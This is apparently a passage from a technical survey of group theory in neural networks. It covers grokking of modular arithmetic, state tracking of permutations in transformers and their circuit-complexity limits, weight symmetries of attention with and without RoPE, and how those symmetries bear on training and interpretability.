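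The same method predicts what a network will learn from other tables. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, the shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all 1 or −1 apart from scale. Neurons concentrated on single members of this basis appeared and grew during training. Group theory gives the same prediction, since XOR is an abelian group operation and the basis vectors are its characters. For a non-abelian group, the matrices no longer commute, so they cannot all share a full set of eigenvectors. They can only be split into common blocks, which again correspond to the irreps.

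In a check on the complete table modulo 7, the simplified equations and the real network agreed on the dominant frequency for 93% of the neurons that developed one. Only about half of the 50 neurons did, and only three frequencies are possible modulo 7.

### Why generalisation comes late

The theorems explain little about grokking, because they cover training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. The average margin reduced to E only because x + y ran through all the numbers. When pairs are missing, the other terms no longer cancel exactly, and the frequencies interfere with one another.

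The paper that proposed the lottery account reports the effect with 75% of the table modulo 23 and strong weight decay. The network first learned the training pairs that also appeared in reverse order. Its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero before it memorised those too. By then test accuracy was about 70%, because the network treats a + b and b + a alike and could answer any test pair whose reverse it had trained on. It failed on all the other test pairs, so the 70% does not reflect partial generalisation.

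By the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, the neurons had already begun to favour single frequencies, though a good deal of other frequencies was still mixed in. In the next stage, reducing the loss strengthened the dominant frequencies while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was too small to change the weights much. Weight decay did the remaining cleanup almost alone, which is why the last part took so long. On this account, the delay is the time weight decay needs to remove what memorisation added.

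*Probability-Signature Dynamics* adds that weight decay sets a threshold for growth. If an amplitude B grows at the rate cB² and decays at the rate λB, for constants c and λ, it increases only if it starts above λ/c. Neurons in which no frequency passes the threshold soon enough shrink away. The experiments trained networks on addition modulo 113, using 80% of the pairs and giving a tenth of those random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training data, including the wrong labels, and scored zero on the test pairs. With a small amount, it generalised but still memorised the wrong labels. With five times as much, it generalised and ignored them, and with ten times as much, it failed to learn.

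In the same experiments, the loss on the wrongly labelled pairs fell faster at first than the loss on the correct ones. When two examples share an input number and a label, a change that helps the model fit one tends to help it fit the other. Two examples in a correct addition table never share both, because adding different numbers to the same number gives different sums, but randomly labelled examples sometimes do. The earliest progress therefore comes more from these chance matches than from learning the addition rule.

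Kumar and colleagues (2024), among others, describe grokking as a transition from a "lazy" regime to a "rich" one. A lazy network fits its examples while its internal features barely change from their random starting values, and the useful features form later, in the rich regime. This agrees with the two-stage picture, but the network trained modulo 23 was not strictly lazy, since single frequencies were emerging while it memorised. Whether a network starts out lazy probably depends on the size of its initial weights and other settings. A paper by He and colleagues lists training on part of the table, and the delay that comes with it, among the open problems, so the explanation is based on measured runs and has not been proved.

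### Models that are not neural networks

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar et al., 2024) studies grokking of modular arithmetic in models trained without backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight in a neural network should change. The method fits a model, then computes the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records how sensitive the model's output is to each direction in its input. It uses this matrix to amplify the directions that affect the output most, then fits the model again.

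If models without neurons also grok, competition between frequencies inside a neuron can't be the general cause of the delay in generalization. Both these models and neural networks learn from the arithmetic table, and both can fit the training examples before finding good features. An explanation that starts from the data therefore seems more likely to apply to both than one that starts from the equations of a squaring neuron, although the existing derivation from the data is also specific to a network with one hidden layer.

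### From two layers to a transformer

The proofs leave out most of the features that distinguish a transformer from other networks. Their networks multiply information about x and y by squaring a sum, whereas a standard transformer can multiply in its attention heads. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues learned its embedding, attention and MLP together, training with weight decay on only part of the table. A theorem that assumes neurons develop independently does not apply when they all depend on an embedding that is also changing.

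The lottery predicts that a wide network covers all the frequencies, but that transformer used only a few. Chughtai and colleagues also found that their transformers learned fewer irreps than their simpler networks. The theory seems right about the kind of feature that emerges, but it does not predict how many features a transformer will learn, and nobody has derived the Clock's attention pattern from these equations.

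Language data violates a more basic assumption of the derivations. The quadratic terms in the gradient dominate only because one input alone gives no information about the answer. In text, a single word gives a good deal of information about which words are likely to come next, so the simpler terms that cancel in modular addition would remain, and for small weights they would be larger than the quadratic terms.

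## Following a long sequence of group elements

The networks described so far multiply just two group elements. A language model that reads a story or a computer program has to keep track of many changes in a row. The simplest mathematical version of this is the word problem, in which the model is given a sequence of group elements and must output their product. Researchers who study language models call tasks like this state tracking.

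Five cups stand in a row. Each input swaps two of them, and the output is their final order, which is one of the 120 permutations in S5. In an easier problem, each input either flips a light switch or does nothing, and the output is whether the light is on. This is a parity counter, and its group has only two elements.

A recurrent network, which reads one input at a time and updates a stored state, can solve both problems with one multiplication per step. A transformer instead processes all positions at once and usually has far fewer layers than inputs, so it can't use a separate layer for each input.

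For the switch, only the number of flips matters. An attention head that weights all positions equally can count them, and an MLP can compute whether the count is odd. Counting isn't enough for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters.

A transformer can still use fewer layers because the group operation is associative. Suppose five cups start as ABCDE, and eight moves swap places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and then the same four pairs again. The first layer combines neighbouring moves, and each later layer combines neighbouring results.

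| Layer | Moves in each group | What each group does to ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | BCADE, ABDEC, BCADE, ABDEC |
| 2 | 4 | BCDEA, BCDEA |
| 3 | 8 | CDEAB |

Each entry describes a rearrangement of the cups rather than their positions, so the first layer can combine moves 5 and 6 without knowing where moves 1 to 4 have put the cups. Doubling the number of moves requires one more layer, so ten layers are enough for 1,000 moves.

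### What a fixed number of layers can do

A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, so pairing fails once the sequence is long enough. For some groups, another method works at every length, even though order matters. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes one for S3. Let a be a swap and b a 3-cycle. Moving a swap past a 3-cycle reverses the cycle, so ab = b⁻¹a. One can therefore move all the swaps to the end if each b counts as +1 when an even number of swaps came before it and as −1 otherwise. In the sequence b a b b a b, the cycles count as +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to 0, and the two swaps cancel, so the product is the identity. The method takes one count of swaps and then one signed count of cycles modulo 3, however long the sequence is.

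A group is solvable if it can be broken down completely into abelian stages like these. This means there is a chain of subgroups from the identity to the whole group, where each subgroup is normal in the next and its cosets there form an abelian group. Solvable groups need not be abelian. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) gives the symmetry groups of regular polygons as examples, and identifies A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, as the smallest group that is not solvable. S5 contains A5, so it isn't solvable either. S4, the group for four cups, is solvable.

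Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and gates that each take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input length. NC1 contains TC0. It also contains the word problem of every finite group, because a circuit can multiply neighboring elements in pairs, halving the length of the sequence each time.

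*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) applies Barrington's theorem to language models. The theorem is that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is complete for NC1, which means that any problem in NC1 can be translated into it. The translation uses permutations to compute logical operations. For the "and" of two conditions, the first entry in the sequence is a permutation g if the first condition holds and the identity otherwise. The second entry is a permutation h or the identity, depending on the second condition, and the last two entries are the inverses of the first two, in the same order. The product is ghg⁻¹h⁻¹ if both conditions hold and the identity if either fails. In A5, one can choose two 5-cycles g and h for which ghg⁻¹h⁻¹ is also a 5-cycle, and use it as an input to the next "and". In a solvable group, nesting this construction gives only the identity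 after a fixed number of levels.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, if the number of digits it computes with grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended this to precision far beyond practical use. If such a transformer could follow five cups through sequences of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Theorists generally assume that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that we don't know whether TC0 contains every regular language, that is, every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve.

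The limit applies to a single model that has to handle sequences of every length. If each round of pairing took two layers, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion moves. The theorem therefore doesn't explain cases where a large model loses track after a hundred swaps.

### Shortcuts

Many changes in a program or a story are irreversible. Assigning a new value to a variable erases the old one, so assignments have no inverses and do not form a group. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata, which cover both reversible and irreversible changes. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. It proves that combining the changes in pairs always gives a shortcut with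 logarithmic depth.

For shortcuts of fixed depth they use the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that a chain of elementary parts can simulate any finite automaton. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) describes the theorem as generalising the decomposition of finite groups into simple ones. Each part is either a memory cell, which keeps or overwrites its value, or a simple group. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that each part receives the original input and the states of the parts before it. The method for S3 is such a chain, with a parity counter followed by a counter modulo 3 whose direction depends on the parity.

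If the automaton is solvable, the only groups in the chain are counters modulo a prime. A transformer can run a counter by spreading its attention evenly and using an MLP to compute the remainder, and it can run a memory cell by attending to the most recent overwrite. The length of the chain depends on the automaton, not on the input, so a fixed number of layers is enough. However, the proven bound on the width grows exponentially with the number of states, and the theorem gives no practical way to find the chain.

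The algebraic route is not always the shortest, either. For a walker on a line of n squares with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for every n, which works by locating the last wall the walker touched. They saw attention heads that did this in one trained transformer.

They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including those for A5 and S5. Non-abelian groups needed more layers. Training was unstable. They did not claim that the networks had learned the constructions used in the proofs.

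These solutions were also brittle. On the parity task, accuracy fell when the test sequences contained an unusual number of flips or were longer than those in training. This would happen if the network counted the flips and had learned which counts are odd only for the counts it had seen. A recurrent network stayed at 100%, presumably because it only has to store one bit.

### What training finds in small networks

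Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) follow the training of a two-layer network that receives k group elements at once and must output their product. Each element is represented by a reshuffled copy of one fixed list of numbers, the encoding x. If x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the elements are arbitrary labels, like tokens. The neurons apply a polynomial of degree k, and training starts from very small weights.

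Using alternating gradient flows, they prove that dormant neurons turn towards one irrep at a time. If the neurons keep to that irrep while they grow, the network learns the irreps one after another. The next one is always the remaining irrep with the highest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ · d_ρ)^((k−1)/2)

where x̂(ρ) is the Fourier coefficient of the encoding, ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the most by which this matrix can stretch a vector, and d_ρ is the dimension of the irrep. C_ρ is 1 if the irrep equals its complex conjugate and 2 if it doesn't. The encoding therefore sets the order, and the group only supplies the list.

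With the single-1 encoding, the numerator is always 1, so networks learn low-dimensional irreps first. For k = 2, a real irrep of dimension four scores 0.5, compared with 1 for an irrep of dimension one. For k = 8, the four-dimensional irrep scores only 1/128. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the smaller difference at k = 2 is why Chughtai and colleagues, who worked with pairs, could hardly detect the preference for simple irreps that they had expected. This explanation is incomplete, because Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one of the two four-dimensional irreps of S5 more often than the other, although both have the same score.

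Two-layer networks are poorly suited to long sequences. The network has to multiply k numbers, one from each input, using neurons that can only raise a sum to a power. Two numbers take two neurons, since 4uv = (u + v)² − (u − v)². For k numbers, the general version of this identity needs a neuron for every pattern of plus and minus signs, and the number of patterns doubles with each additional input. For the integers modulo 7, a width of (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · 3 is enough, which is 18 neurons for k = 2, 3,456 for k = 8, and about 1.7 million for k = 16. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and their 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups were consistent with this.

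Depth removes the problem. A recurrent network can multiply in one element at a time, taking about k steps with a width that does not depend on k. A deep network can multiply neighbouring pairs, as in the table of cups, using about log₂ k layers, or three layers for eight elements. Both constructions multiply each irrep separately throughout. The researchers chose the weights for these constructions by hand. They found a matching structure in trained recurrent networks for one family of abelian groups, but do not prove that training reaches it.

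### How language models track permutations

Li and colleagues looked for such methods in trained language models. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, some pretrained on text and some not, on sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. At each position the model had to output the product so far.

To find out how the models computed the product, they ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. One layer at a time, they patched the activations at all positions up to some point from one run into the other. If a model pairs neighbours, information about the first permutation moves twice as far along the sequence with every layer, so the patch has to cover twice as many positions at each successive layer to change the answer. Some models showed this pattern. Others first computed whether the product was even or odd, which is the value of the sign irrep, and then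 computed the rest by what looked like pairing. Attention heads in their early layers attended to the odd permutations, which a model has to count to find the parity.

Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce models that used different methods. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn plain pairing, while those trained from scratch tended to compute parity first. The researchers could also influence which method a model learned, for example by training it to predict parity before giving it the full task. Models that used plain pairing were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply not far beyond the training length.

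In the models that computed parity first on S3, the activations for the six products formed a triangular prism. Parity separated the two triangular ends, and each of the three long edges joined an even permutation to an odd one. Any way of pairing the even permutations of S3 with the odd ones gives the cosets of some two-element subgroup, so the prism doesn't show whether the model uses cosets.

S3 is solvable, so a fixed-depth method exists for it, but Li and colleagues found no sign that the models used it. Pairing would produce the patching patterns they saw, but the patterns don't prove that the models pair elements. The models had also been trained on permutations, so the experiment doesn't show how a model tracks events in ordinary text.

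### Writing the steps down

The TC0 limit assumes that the model answers as soon as it has read the input. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can read them back and use the text as the memory that a transformer lacks. To follow the cups, it only has to write the current order after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length. If the growth is logarithmic, the model gains little. If it is linear, an idealised transformer with a slightly modified normalisation can recognise every regular language, and so solve the word problem of any finite group.

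Recent models broadly fit this pattern. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave ten of them documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at either length. Five of the ten models solved at most one of the longest documents. When Lee asked models only to list the swaps and left the multiplication to a small program, all seven that he tested at every length got every document right. The models could read the events, and the errors came from combining them. This is a company preprint with only five documents per length, so the ranking of the models means little.

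Another of Lee's results shows that the theorem is far from explaining such failures. A model with 27 billion parameters multiplied two permutations from S5 correctly in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning, and in 96 with intermediate steps. The theorem's limit concerns sequences of unbounded length, so it cannot explain errors on a sequence of two, and the small networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the entire multiplication table of S5. Lee warns that the limit does not establish why models make errors on finite inputs.

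*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether the algebra predicts where models fail. It uses the Krohn-Rhodes parts to sort tasks into four levels, which correspond to kinds of assignment in a program:

| Level | Typical step | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a constant once | Cells that can change only once |
| 2 | Overwrite a variable | Memory cells |
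| 3 | Add 5 to a variable | Memory cells and counters |
| 4 | Swap two variables | Any, including non-solvable groups |

If TC0 and NC1 differ, an idealised transformer can handle exactly the first three levels. It attends only to the best-matching positions, and its precision grows with the input length. A model closer to real transformers, with mostly fixed precision, cannot handle some tasks even at the second level when input length is unlimited.

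The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the first two levels at those lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences, and did not fully learn the fourth level at any length. Models with a recurrent component handled the first three levels at up to 64,000 assignments. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) also found that suitable recurrent networks succeeded and transformers failed on permutations written as code.

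The same benchmark included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the third and fourth when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The hierarchy is a fair guide to difficulty, but these models failed at both the third and fourth levels, which Barrington's theorem sharply separates. Given the unproved assumption, group theory can establish that no fixed-depth method exists for some tasks, but only experiments can show whether a model has learned a method that does exist.

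Permutation tasks also leave out much of what a reader keeps track of. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that the A5 word problem has a fixed set of states and deterministic updates, and recommends more realistic tasks as targets for new designs. Siems and colleagues similarly note that the text of code does not always show which change took place. When they hid some of the changes, the recurrent networks that had done well on permutations could do worse than older, nonlinear ones.

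## Symmetries of a transformer's weights

The groups in the previous sections came from the task. A transformer also has weight symmetries, which are changes to its weights that leave the function it computes unchanged. These symmetries exist before training and do not depend on the task. For attention layers, theorists have listed them and proved that the list is complete under mild conditions.

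### Changes that cancel

An attention head scores a pair of positions with two matrices. Its query weights W_Q turn the vector at one position into a query q, its key weights W_K turn the vector at the other into a key k, and the score is the dot product of q and k. Now multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix A, and W_K by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The new score is

(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

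For example, the query q = (1, 2) and the key k = (3, 1) have the score 3 + 2 = 5. If A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (4, 2), the key becomes (1.5, −0.5), and the score is still 6 − 1 = 5.

The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. The head computes a value with W_V and writes it to the residual stream with W_O, so what it copies depends only on the product W_O·W_V. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O·B⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible B.

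Swapping two heads in a layer leaves its output unchanged because the layer adds up the results of its heads. Two neurons in an MLP layer can also be swapped if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries across architectures. A ReLU neuron's weights can also be rescaled, because doubling its incoming weights doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights undoes this. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar rescaling for the MLP layers of Llama-style models.

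### The full group and its size

Write GL(n) for the group of invertible n × n matrices. Take a layer with h heads, whose queries and keys have dimension d_k and whose values have dimension d_v. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the symmetry group of standard multi-head attention is

(GL(d_k)^h × GL(d_v)^h) ⋊ S_h

Each symmetry consists of one matrix A and one matrix B for every head, together with an ordering of the heads. The sign ⋊ indicates that reordering the heads also reorders their matrices. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full column rank and that a condition called head-wise attention controllability holds.

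*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) determined the symmetry group of an attention layer. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, state the result with conditions that are easier to picture. The matrices must have full rank, and no two heads may have the same product W_QᵀW_K. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions, which are needed to rule out extra symmetries. If W_Q had lower rank, the queries would never point in some directions, and one could change the keys along those directions without affecting the attention scores. Two heads with the same product would always attend to the same positions, so they would act as one head of twice the width, and one could mix their values without changing the output.

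One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64. Every A and every B has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so the layer's weights can move in 12 · 2 · 4,096 = 98,304 directions without changing its output. The layer's four attention matrices have 4 · 768² = 2,359,296 entries, so about 4% of them are redundant. The total over 12 layers is 1.18 million, consistent with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a transformer with 110 million parameters.

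With h heads, a fraction 1/(2h) of the attention weights is redundant, so half would be redundant with a single full-width head. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) argues that dividing attention into heads reduces redundancy as a side effect, because the division is usually meant to let a layer attend to several kinds of information at once.

The count covers only the matrices, but GPT-2 also has key biases, which add the same amount to all the scores of a given query. The softmax, which turns a head's scores into shares adding up to 1, depends only on the differences between scores, so these biases have no effect.

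Wang and Wang applied transformations from the group to pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to machine precision. Transformations outside the group caused large errors. Testing a few of these cannot rule out other symmetries outside the group, so the claim that the group is complete depends on the proof.

### How rotary position encoding shrinks the group

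GPT-2 adds position information to the token vectors before the first layer. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the 64 coordinates of a query or key into 32 planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends only on the difference between the two positions.

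The new score is qᵀAᵀRA⁻ᵀk, where R keeps Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ from cancelling directly. It equals the old score for all queries and keys only if A commutes with every such rotation, so A cannot mix planes that turn at different speeds. Within one plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with the rotations have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which combine a rotation with a change of scale. They multiply like the complex numbers a + bi, so Tran and colleagues describe what remains of GL(64) as 32 nonzero complex numbers. The number of free entries falls from 4,096 to 64. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), a companion paper by Wang and Wang, gives the general reduction as d_k² to d_k.

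The rotations R form a representation of the group of integers, which here stand for distances, and the planes are its real irreducible representations. A small piece of representation theory is therefore built into the architecture.

RoPE does not rotate the values, so the matrices B are unaffected. A layer with GPT-2's dimensions and RoPE would have 49,920 redundant directions, about half as many as without RoPE. Adding sinusoidal position vectors to the input, as the first transformers did, does not change the group.

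Tran and colleagues conclude that attention with RoPE can represent a strictly larger class of functions than attention without it, and offer this as a reason for RoPE's popularity. A smaller symmetry group does mean that fewer weight settings produce the same function. But the larger class does not include every function that ordinary attention can represent. An ordinary head can ignore distance completely with nonzero scores, which a RoPE head cannot do. The additional functions also aren't necessarily useful.

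### Coordinates with and without a meaning

Suppose a researcher finds that the first coordinate of a head's query is large whenever the token is a name. In a model without RoPE, a suitable A would move this pattern to another coordinate or spread it over all 64 without changing the model's behavior. The finding therefore depends on which of many equivalent weight settings training reached. RoPE fixes the planes, so each plane's contribution to a score is well defined, but the two coordinates within a plane still are not.

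The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V do not have this problem, since A and B cancel in them. The first determines how strongly any two vectors in the residual stream attract each other's attention, and the second determines what the head writes when it attends to a vector. (With RoPE, the first product has a rotation in the middle and there is one for every distance.)

Some methods rank heads by the size of the loss gradient, but this ranking can change even when the model's function stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves the function unchanged, but halves the gradient for the queries and doubles it for the keys. Similarly, the weights of two separately trained models can look far apart even when the models compute nearly the same thing, so Tran and colleagues align the heads and their matrices before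 comparing them.

MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Take two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1), which give the activations (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A rotation before the ReLU therefore cannot in general be undone after it, although a reordering can. The neurons form what researchers call a preferred basis, in which each neuron is well defined except for its place in the list. Nanda and colleagues could therefore meaningfully report how many of their 512 neurons fitted a wave of a single frequency. A similar count of query coordinates would have meant little, because standard attention applies no function to each coordinate of a query separately before the dot product, and so singles out no axis.

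A preferred basis does not guarantee that single neurons are interpretable, since the features that a researcher wants may still lie along other directions.

The residual stream has an intermediate degree of symmetry. In *Toward manifest relationality in transformers via symmetry reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) argue that MLP activation functions, normalisation and biases limit this symmetry because they depend on a choice of coordinates. Activation functions seem the weakest of these reasons, because they act after a weight matrix that can absorb any rotation of the stream. Standard layer normalisation does single out a direction, because it subtracts the mean of all coordinates from each one.

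### What stays constant during training

Weight symmetries also affect the path training takes. In the simplest case, the loss depends only on the product of one query weight u and one key weight v. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to uv, gradient flow changes u at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu. Both u² and v² then change at the rate −2guv, so u² − v² stays constant.

If training starts at u = 2 and v = 1, then u² − v² = 3. If the best product uv is 0, training ends at u = √3 ≈ 1.73 and v = 0, although u = 0 with any v would be equally good. The random start sets the value of the conserved quantity, which determines which of many equivalent endpoints training reaches. For a whole head, the same calculation shows that the matrix W_Q·W_Qᵀ − W_K·W_Kᵀ stays constant. The fixed ratio of input to output amplitude in the theory of modular addition is another example.

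*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives all such laws for a single attention layer and examines how well they hold in more realistic training. With weight decay, the conserved quantity includes a factor that grows with time, so u² − v² itself shrinks towards zero. With stochastic gradient descent, the laws hold up to an error proportional to the square of the step size. With a simplified version of Adam, however, no conserved quantities appeared in numerical tests of an attention layer, except in the trivial case of single numbers. Variants of Adam are the usual choice for training language models, so these laws explain little about how such models reach their weights.

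Optimisers with momentum have a different kind of conserved quantity. They treat the weights like a moving ball, and rotating W_Q and W_K together changes neither the loss nor the ball's speed. Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity from every continuous symmetry of a physical system, and for these rotations that quantity is angular momentum. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts 580,608 independent rotations in GPT-2 small. This is about half the number of redundant directions, because the others stretch the weights and so change the ball's speed.

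### Breaking the symmetry or removing it

The angular momentum matters most for Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that needs less memory than AdamW (Adam with weight decay). ECD has no friction, so any energy that goes into rotation is unavailable for reducing the loss. It also changes direction slightly at random to explore, which builds up angular momentum.

Silverstein and colleagues propose to break the symmetry. They add a random vector to all the queries of a head and another to its values, and draw new ones for each batch of training data. The network cannot adjust these vectors. Rotating W_Q and W_K now changes the scores, because the added vector doesn't rotate with them. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens, and report the better of two runs for each optimiser (lower loss is better):

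| Optimiser | Loss, ordinary attention | Loss, broken symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Momentum (SGDM) | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

As the theory predicts, the optimisers that at least roughly preserve the rotational symmetry improved, while AdamW, which already breaks it by rescaling every coordinate separately, got worse. The gain for ECD held over four seeds, with the average loss falling from 3.88 to 3.39.

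The practical gain is less certain. All these models used PReLU, an unusual activation function. When the researchers replaced it with GELU, the standard for GPT-2, breaking the symmetry improved ECD by only 0.03. The GELU models with ordinary attention already had a loss of 3.17, lower than any in the table. On a set of logic puzzles, the 12 modified ECD models gained an average of 4.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Silverstein and colleagues do not consider this gain statistically significant.

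The change also made one direction in each head meaningful. The added query vector has a fixed average, and a token gets more attention if its key points in the direction of that average. In one first-layer head, the most favoured tokens included "Given", "Considering" and "Assuming", and all 12 models favoured words that start sentences. But after training the model uses only the average vector. Rotations that keep this vector fixed still don't change the model's function, so most query coordinates remain arbitrary.

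François and Ravera prefer to remove the redundancy rather than break it, by describing the model with quantities that A and B cannot change. One of their schemes trains the product W_QᵀW_K directly instead of its two factors. In GPT-2 small, this product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Enforcing that limit makes training harder, but without it the head would be a different, larger model with six times as many numbers to store. François and Ravera also allow only rotations for queries and keys, on the grounds that other matrices would change the dot product. However, any invertible matrix applied to the queries preserves the dot product if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys, so their reduction leaves part of the redundancy in place.

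Another of their schemes keeps the ordinary weights but removes the part of every update that points along a redundant direction. This would not change plain gradient descent, because the loss is constant along these directions and so the gradient has no component there. It could matter for momentum or Adam. The published article states that it contains no benchmarked implementation and claims no gains in speed or accuracy. Of the two proposals, only symmetry breaking has experimental results, and they are promising mainly for optimisers that few people use to train language models.

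### Symmetries of the training algorithm

A training procedure can have a symmetry that the trained network lacks. In a fully connected network, every neuron of the first layer receives every input. If the initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, the network will learn just as well on average when the pixels of all training and test images are shuffled in the same way. The trained network does not have this symmetry, unlike the group-operation networks whose scores changed correspondingly when their inputs changed. Renaming the tokens is also a symmetry of the training procedure, which is why multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 96 were the same task for the transformers of Power and colleagues.

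*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) shows that such symmetries also limit what an algorithm can learn efficiently. If the algorithm can learn a function f, it can learn every version of f with transformed inputs equally well. When there are too many versions with too little in common, gradient descent cannot distinguish them.

Suppose the input is 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and f is the product of ten of them. Shuffling the inputs can turn f into the product of any other ten, which gives 184,756 versions. These functions are characters of the group of sign patterns, so they are orthogonal, and the squared correlations of any fixed function with all of them add up to at most 1. The average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/184,756. For products of 50 out of 100 inputs, the bound is about 10⁻²⁹. The gradient depends on f only through such correlations.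 Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that when the gradients contain some noise, training needs an enormous number of steps, very large steps or extremely precise gradients. The argument does not apply to products of only a few inputs, or of nearly all of them, because they have far fewer versions.

A second result concerns modular addition with many inputs, each +1 or −1, where the target is their sum modulo 8 with some noise added. Assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights cannot learn this sum by stochastic gradient descent in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The small networks that learn modular addition readily have just two inputs. The difficulty comes from the learning algorithm, which treats all sign patterns alike, rather than from the group, since a network designed to compute the sum would succeed at once.

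### From a well-defined quantity to a finding

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) applies weight symmetry to interpretability with a measure that can be computed without any text. The measure is how much RoPE's rotations change a head's query-key product, relative to the product without rotation, averaged over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The head's remaining symmetries do not change the result.

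In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the measure was low for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all among the lowest 7% of heads in one model, but only among the lowest 30% in the largest. Bento concludes that a low value is necessary for induction but not sufficient, which is a strong claim to base on a correlation. The measure also depends on more than a head's behaviour, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can change the measure without changing the attention.

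Symmetry guaranteed that the number was worth computing, but Bento learned that it was related to induction only by running the models on repeated random sequences and seeing which heads copied. Similarly, *The underlying structures of self-attention* found that models trained on the full context of a sentence develop symmetric attention patterns, while models trained to predict one word at a time develop directional ones. Both kinds of model have the matrices A and B, so these matrices cannot explain the difference, which came from the training objective.

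## How symmetry in text produces circles and curves in language models

A transformer has weight symmetries regardless of its training text, but some shapes in its activations seem to come from the text. Engels and colleagues found that a language model's activations for the twelve months lie near a circle in calendar order. Activations for historical years lie along a rippled curve. Researchers can also recover the latitude and longitude of places with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fit to known examples.

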